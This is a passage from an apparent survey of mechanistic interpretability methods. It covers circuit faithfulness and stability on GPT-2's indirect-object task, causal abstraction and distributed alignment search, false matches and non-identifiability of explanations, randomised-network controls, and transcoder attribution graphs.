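The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, although two circuits that programmers had built into networks passed them. Failing equivalence is not very damaging, because a circuit that does slightly worse than the full model on nearly every prompt will fail, however small the difference. Failing independence is more serious, because it means the components outside the circuit still carry information relevant to the task. As for minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections without much effect on its faithfulness.

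Shi and colleagues also compared the circuit with random ones. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size, which supports a limited claim that the circuit is necessary. But when they used activations from similar prompts for the knockouts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. They conclude that knockout damage is not enough to evaluate a circuit. The indirect-object circuit is clearly better than a random selection, but it is far from the only part of the model that does this task.

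### Different prompts, different circuits

Finding 26 heads by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers now use programs that estimate the importance of every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the results depend on the sample of prompts. They first computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small. Even these varied across prompts, and the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average. In a fast approximation called edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

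Méloux and colleagues then redrew the prompts at random 100 times and ran the search again on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

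Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the indirect-object task in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one circuit's overlap with a typical one was only 0.07. However, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is mainly evidence that the search method works poorly at those settings.

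But some of the variation comes from the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that GPT-2's circuits cluster by the order of the names, so "Mary and John … John" leads to different circuits from "John and Mary … John". This may be why Miller and colleagues found that the original circuit scored consistently higher with the second order. In Pythia, the wording of the sentence matters more than the order of the names.

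Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report the same dependence on templates for all three tasks they studied, including this one. They doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, because it finds a common core in seven circuits: one for the indirect-object task as a whole, one for a single prompt, and one for each of five paraphrases of that prompt.

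Wu and colleagues also address the wide spread of scores across individual prompts, which Miller and colleagues had taken as a sign that the circuit works only on average. The most extreme scores occur where the model barely distinguishes the two answers, so the ratio has a tiny denominator, as in the 500% example above. This explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent well, but it is less clear that it explains the spread among the middle half of the prompts, whose scores span as much as 50 percentage points.

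Wu and colleagues' search method, which weights the gradients more carefully, finds circuits that overlap across samples at least as much as those from the standard method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*.

Researchers still have to decide what counts as a correct result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares the top heads from six algorithms with those that Wang and colleagues found. This is a natural check, but it depends on their choice of prompts and ablation. Mueller and colleagues instead measure recovery at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They give separate scores for finding components that help the model and for matching its behaviour, including its mistakes. Neither approach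 controls for methods that find structure where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing for this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The control matters here because a more flexible method has found perfect matches for this task in random networks.

### From one name to a passage

All of this evidence concerns a choice between two names, in sentences from a few templates. The explanation is partial even for that one word, because the logit difference compares only the two names. The correct name has an average probability of 49%, so the model often gives substantial probability to words that are neither name. Explaining why the model writes "Mary" and not "the" would require a score that covers the whole vocabulary, and ablations that do not preserve the information that a name comes next.

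Explaining a longer passage would require an account of every generation step, with circuits for grammar, topic and facts as well as names, and a rule for when each circuit applies. The explanation would also have to trace effects through the generated prefix, because patching a name mover head could change a pronoun two sentences later even if that head does nothing at the later step. Measuring these effects would require patching the head, letting the model continue generating, and comparing many continuations with and without the patch.

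Small errors would also accumulate over a long passage. If a set of circuits reproduced the model's most probable token 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a 200-token passage exactly only $0.99^{200}\approx13\%$ of the time. Exact agreement may be too strict a standard, but with a looser one, researchers would have to decide which differences between two passages matter. The indirect-object task avoids that decision because there are only two answers to compare.

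## Matching a network to a simple algorithm by swapping activations

Wang and colleagues summarised their circuit for identifying indirect objects as a simple algorithm, but most of their scores measured whether the circuit's heads were enough to produce the answer, not whether they carry out the algorithm's steps. Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It treats the network and the algorithm as structural causal models and requires corresponding interventions on them to have corresponding effects.

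### When two causal models agree

The network is the low-level model, and its variables are the activations. The algorithm is the high-level model, with only a few variables, such as a running total. An alignment map specifies which activations represent each of the algorithm's variables and how to read that variable's value from them.

Write $N_i(x)$ for the state of the network when it runs on input $x$ under intervention $i$, and $A_j(x)$ for the state of the algorithm under intervention $j$. The alignment map provides a translation $\tau$ from network states to algorithm states, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention in a stated set,

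$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=A_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give a slightly more general form of this condition in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own non-overlapping block of activations.

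The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) does not specify which interventions to test. Researchers usually choose interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it has on another input. In the network, this is activation patching with a specific prediction about the new output.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $P=a+b$ and then $P+c$. The base input is 2 + 3 + 4, so $P$ is 5 and the output is 9. The source input is 6 + 1 + 7, so $P$ is 7 and the output is 14. If $P$ takes its source value in the base run, the algorithm outputs 7 + 4 = 11. To test the network, a researcher swaps the activations that supposedly hold $P$ and checks whether the network prints 11. Other hypotheses about what those activations hold lead to different predictions:

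| Hypothesis | Value in base run | Value in source run | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 5 | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| $b+c$ | 7 | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| $a+c$ | 6 | 13 | 13 + 3 = 16 |
| $a+b+c$ | 9 | 14 | 14 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts. For a set $D$ of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$,

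$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after the swap}=\text{algorithm's output after the swap}\big]$$

The score compares only final outputs, usually a single token. A perfect score on a sample of pairs is also weaker than exact abstraction, which covers every pair. Checking every pair is feasible on a small enough task. For example, a task whose inputs are three numbers from 1 to 10 has only 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

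Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on this addition task and tested these hypotheses layer by layer. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In between, swapping $a+b$ was more accurate than swapping either of the other two partial sums, probably because the model reads from left to right and can use the first number, but not the third, while it processes the second. No partial sum could be swapped with full accuracy in those layers.

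The hypothesis $a+b+c$ scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. It predicts only that the base run will produce the source's answer, which happens whenever the swap copies everything that affects the output. So a perfect score is informative only if the algorithm makes specific predictions.

### Searching for the right directions

A network can store several variables in the same neurons. Suppose it stores $P$ and $c$ in two neurons as $(P+c,\;P-c)$ and prints the first. With the inputs above, the neurons hold (9, 1) in the base run and (14, 0) in the source run. Swapping the first neuron makes the network print 14, and swapping the second leaves the output at 9. But swapping only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which depends on $P$ alone, gives (11, 3), so the network prints 11, matching the algorithm's output when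 $P$ is swapped.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent. It learns a matrix $R$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and replaces the base activations $h_b$ with

$$h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

where $h_s$ are the source activations. The part along the chosen directions now comes from the source, and the rest stays as it was. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

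Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many directions each variable needs. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

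| What the algorithm computes before answering | Best IIA | IIA with random directions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca makes two yes-or-no comparisons and combines the results. The first row is a less detailed version of this account because it does not specify how the model checks the upper limit. The matching activations appeared one or two tokens after the price and again at the end of the prompt.

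The alignments carried over to new conditions. Directions learned for the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Directions learned with yes-or-no answers scored 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" or "False". In a network with random weights, the same search scored at most 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer, and the score fell to 0% in the transfer tests.

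This is good evidence that something like the two comparisons takes place, but the account is incomplete. The scores in the table are the highest across many layers and token positions, from the best of three training runs. Alpaca's own mistakes do not explain all the failures, because the two-comparison algorithm still scored only 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly. Wu and colleagues wrote that a score of 100% would identify a correct, though perhaps not unique, causal structure, but later work has cast doubt on even that claim.

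### A patch through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can have the predicted effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Its simplest example is a network that returns its input. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. Since $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is always zero, the input reaches the output only through $h_3$.

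With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, swapping only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. Swapping $h_3$ would have given the same output, but this swap left $h_3$ unchanged. It used the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to activate $h_2$, which does affect the output.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that holds the order of the two names and swapped it between sentences that differed only in that order. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where anything above 100% means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong one:

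| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| A learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that every layer adds to) | 140.7% | 74.8% |

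Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model, but swapping them along just one direction removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output by itself. Such parts are easy to find because at least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's activations don't affect its output. The direction in the residual stream depended much less on the corresponding part, and removing that part still left an effect of 127.5%.

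Wu, Geiger and others published a reply in 2024. They argued, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), that a faithful representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses such directions is not necessarily misleading.

The three-value network supports the reply. For input $x$, the hidden state is the sum of a part along (1, 1, 0), which is $(x/2,\,x/2,\,0)$, and a remainder, $(x/2,\,-x/2,\,x)$. The first part contributes $x$ to the output, and the remainder contributes $-x+x=0$. So the supposedly illusory direction can equally well be described as the one that carries the input. Makelov and colleagues concede this in a note, but argue that in the real examples such a description would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

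That seems a good answer for GPT-2's MLP. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the layer contains two representations of name order that normally cancel out, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. Still, they could not have found the problem from the swap alone. They also had to compare it with swapping the whole layer and know from earlier work where the signal normally travels.

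### When every algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In general, a researcher can apply any invertible function $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, apply $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network continue. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, which are the kind that researchers test. It makes five assumptions:

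- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
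- The network already solves the task.

The proof constructs $\phi$ as a kind of lookup table. Because the inputs are countable and each has its own activations, $\phi$ can encode the entire input in every coordinate, so the value of any variable can be computed from any one coordinate. A swap creates a combination that no single input produces, such as one coordinate from 6 + 1 + 7 and the others from 2 + 3 + 4. Since ordinary runs never use this combination, $\phi^{-1}$ can map it anywhere, and the proof maps it to activations from which the network prints 11. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for every combination to have its own.

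Every swap now has the effect that the algorithm predicts, even if the network never adds 7 and 4 or does anything similar, because the alignment map carries out the algorithm's computation.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used invertible neural networks as maps and tested them on the indirect-object task, with an algorithm whose single variable records whether the first or the second person does the giving. For Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the accuracy reached 100% at all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover this result. The maps presumably learned the task themselves from the million swaps in their training data.

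In the largest model, the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. The formulas "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)" and "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)" always give the same result but involve different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to use the first formula's steps and another to use the second's. Linear maps distinguished the two algorithms, with near-perfect scores for the correct one and about 0.75 and 0.65 for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results from random networks, because these networks had learned an algorithm and the method could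 not identify it.

### Attempts to rule out false matches

Allowing only linear maps prevents them from acting as arbitrary lookup tables, but it assumes that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. If large models have them too, a search limited to linear maps would miss them. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe that the representations are linear. They also note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

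*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose one direction in a model's activations separates inputs by some property, and an unrelated direction steers the output. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the property appears to control the output. The paper proves this is possible whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough, and gives stricter conditions under which rotations alone can do it.

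In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject determined whether its verb was singular or plural, so that "The woman next to the counter" led to "are". No competent model of English works this way, so the match is easy to recognize as spurious. Their second example, from two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. In 27 + 64, the units carry a one to the tens, so swapping in "no carry" should change 91 to 81. Rotations could not make this change reliably, but adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions did.

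Yet removing those two dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components could have compensated for the loss, so that result is not decisive. Stronger evidence is that a map of the same kind could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

Testing on new inputs helps detect maps that memorise their training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on names absent from its training data, it failed on the random model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. Their main test had not revealed this problem, because its new sentences used familiar names. Researchers therefore have to guess what a map could have memorised and withhold it from training. Testing on new inputs does not rule out the false matches in *Parasite Features*, which also worked on held-out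 prompts.

Pîslar and colleagues address the separate problem that a single algorithm often fits only some inputs. They combine several simple algorithms and learn which one to apply to each input, including one with no intermediate steps. An algorithm without intermediate steps matches trivially, so they report both the accuracy and the number of inputs explained by an algorithm that has them. On an arithmetic task and a logic task, combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms at every level of accuracy. The method assumes that the network switches methods between inputs. If it doesn't, the freedom to choose an algorithm for each input could still improve the fit. Combining algorithms also does not stop the alignment map from creating a false match.

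In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without naming it. Their method alters parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether the activations of these variants are as similar to the other model's as to the original's. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it depends on having the right circuit, and someone still has to work out what the shared algorithm is.

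## Several incompatible explanations of one network

Most of the tests described so far evaluate one explanation at a time. A circuit passes if it reproduces a model's answers, and an algorithm passes if it predicts the effects of swaps, but passing does not show how many other explanations would also pass. Finding out requires listing every candidate, which is feasible only for tiny networks.

### Listing every candidate

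In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard used small networks trained on toy tasks to test whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence leaves only one explanation or one class of equivalent explanations. They tried both of the usual search strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect objects. The other is to choose an algorithm and then look for activations that carry it out, as in distributed alignment search.

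Neither strategy produced a single explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the same algorithm could fit different parts of a network equally well.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network answers yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Neuron $E$ is 1 if either input is on, neuron $B$ is 1 if both are, and the network answers yes if $E-B$ is above one half. Someone could describe the last step as "$E$ and not $B$" or as "exactly one of $E$ and $B$". Both descriptions fit all four possible inputs, because $B$ is never on without $E$. They disagree only if a researcher turns $B$ on without $E$, by taking $E$ from a run with both inputs off and $B$ from a run with both on. The network then computes $0-1=-1$ and answers no,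 so "$E$ and not $B$" is correct.

An intervention settles the matter here, but the algorithms with perfect interchange intervention accuracy had already passed intervention tests, so it is more troubling that there are so many of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the enumeration also produced incompatible explanations for random networks, and that many incompatible circuits remained after selecting for both faithfulness and small size.

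### The salmon and the random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed predictive by chance.

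The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, so this is the easy case. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, which also describe problems in earlier cases:

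| Failure | What goes wrong | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample or settings | Circuits found from redrawn prompts had an average overlap of 0.56 |
| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | No partial sum fitted the middle layers of the addition network |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Non-linear maps fitted two different formulas to one network |
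| Mismatched claim | The measurement is of something other than the claim | Credit on a model's own words was read as evidence against the prompt |

Larger samples and better statistics reduce estimation error but not non-identifiability, which has two sources. The first is too little evidence, which leaves many probes or attribution scores that fit the same observations. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can narrow them down. The second is overdetermination, in which the network contains several sufficient causes. The remedy in that case is to test the network further, usually through more targeted interventions.

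### An explanation as a stand-in for the network

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. A researcher makes three choices: which causal questions matter and how often each is asked ($\mu$), which explanations are allowed ($\mathcal{E}$), and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The error of explanation $e$ is then

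$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. If the questions are interchange interventions and every wrong prediction counts as 1, then $1-L_\mu(e)$ is the interchange intervention accuracy. The explanation is identifiable if only one member of $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

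A worked example returns to the lamp with two switches. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are four possible circuits, and each sets the nodes outside it to zero:

| Circuit | Ordinary runs | After setting $A$ to 1 | After setting $B$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | Wrong if $X=1$ | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| $A$ | Correct | Correct | Wrong if $X=0$ |
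| $B$ | Correct | Wrong if $X=0$ | Correct |
| $A$ and $B$ | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Three circuits are perfect on ordinary runs. Preferring the smallest leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, and no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them. This preference also excludes the only circuit that is correct under both interventions. When some explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, since different pathways may be redundant on different inputs.

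Under this framework, people can still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, but they must state their choice. Which explanation fits best is then a matter of fact.

### Testing against randomised networks

Repeating an analysis on several networks with random weights gives a formal test. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, the estimated p-value is

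$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is $1/21\approx0.048$, just enough for significance at the 5% level.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed only at the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The trained word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

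The sentiment result shows that the probe's success is no evidence of anything BERT learned, though it does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. A random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, and a probe can presumably learn which words go with bad reviews.

Passing a random control does not show that neurons carry information about the input either. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also did almost nothing, because those values barely varied between questions. The model's preference for the right answer depended on the neurons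 being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the study of network internals as a search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and "ontic" (roughly, about what is really in the network). By this standard, if two explanations contradict each other, at least one is wrong about the mechanism, and a method that accepts both has not identified the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has a single natural decomposition regardless of what one wants to explain. It recommends judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

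According to Méloux, Maniu and their co-authors, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but non-uniqueness is a problem if the explanation is supposed to provide understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the practical view, but points out that realists need identifiability too, because they cannot claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out.

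As the practical view holds, a network can have several good descriptions, but they should not disagree about the effect of an intervention someone might make. In the two-node example, $A$ alone predicts ordinary outputs perfectly, but a developer who removed $A$ to switch the behaviour off would see no change.

### When two explanations count as the same

Some explanations that seem to disagree may describe the same thing. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They calibrated their test on networks with known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. With 100 networks for each algorithm, similarity was high between networks that shared an algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting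 and counting, so the score also reflects broad resemblance.

Overdetermination undermines their assumption that altering parts outside a known circuit leaves the algorithm unchanged. In the example above, a researcher who had found only $A$ would alter $B$ and treat the result as the same algorithm, even though it had lost one of its two pathways.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead test whether circuits can replace one another. They extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the task the same but varying the tokens from common to rare. The circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rare tokens. However, connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped copy tokens from the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, a core shared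 by most ranges kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect different computations in these models. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, though the tests could still miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

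*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varies seven choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed. Changing the method can change the question a circuit is used to answer, as Miller and colleagues argued about ablation.

### From toy networks to language models

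GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections and so about $2^{32{,}500}$ possible circuits, which is too many to list. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap with those already found. For the indirect-object task, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

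Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms operate side by side in the intact model, but one of their results casts doubt on this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent pathway, the model should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

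The smallest circuit they found strengthens the doubt. It has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. The circuit cuts off the inputs that determine which words the head attends to, so the head probably attends equally to every word and lowers a name's logit once per occurrence. "John" appears twice, so its logit falls further than that of "Mary". The circuit leaves out the heads that raise the logit of "Mary" in the full model. A circuit that works in isolation shows that the weights contain a solution, but the model may not use that solution.

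A stricter standard also makes the circuits less varied. With another search method, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the search used only the task's answers, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This fits the principle that fewer explanations remain when they must answer more questions, though circuits with an overlap of 0.34 are still far from identical.

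Yavuz applied exhaustive listing to language models by restricting it to 12 neurons at a time, which gives 4,096 subsets. In one example, a model correctly answers that Scar killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer changes to Simba if 12 selected neurons are set to the values they take when the model is asked who the main character is. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, setting all 12 neurons in this way changed the answers to 28 such questions. For 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

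Such pairs appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but additive effects could produce this pattern, and the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into three separate groups that each change it. If it starts at 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The number of "sufficient causes" therefore depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, and finding separate groups does not show that the model has separate mechanisms.

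*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent across inputs, but are also similar across unrelated tasks because they consist largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary with the inputs. A researcher could therefore find one stable circuit or many different ones in the same model, depending on whether they study components or neurons.

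As in the toy networks, many different subsets of a language model can produce the same answers. It is less clear whether incompatible algorithms would survive equally thorough testing in a language model. The resampling experiments on GPT-2 small and Llama do not settle this. Méloux and colleagues found more variation in the larger Llama models, but they caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability and do not prove it, because limited data and approximate search methods also cause instability.

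## Graphs of learned features traced in a substitute model

Circuits made of individual neurons are hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that replaces neurons with learned features that are easier to label. The method then traces how these features lead to one token of a model's output. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was selling at the time, and called the results attribution graphs.

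### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This can work if only a few concepts are present at once.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find these directions. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z_j$, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ by adding up one direction $d_j$ for each active feature:

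$$\hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

The standard training method minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features inactive. A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserts both into GPT-2 small, so that features affect one another linearly except for their effects on attention patterns. The paper uses the resulting graphs to study tasks including indirect-object identification.

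### Building a graph that matches exactly

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from a single layer's residual stream but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

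Their largest transcoders had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for a small 18-layer model. Substituting these predictions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. To explain one token after a particular prompt, the researchers adapt the replacement model to that prompt:

1. They run the original model and store its attention patterns, which record how much each position attends to each earlier one. They also store the numbers that the model divides by when it normalises activations. Both stay fixed from here on.
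2. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. They compute the direct effect of each active feature on each later feature and on the output.
4. They remove the parts of the graph with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
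5. They label the remaining features and merge related ones into groups, mostly by hand.

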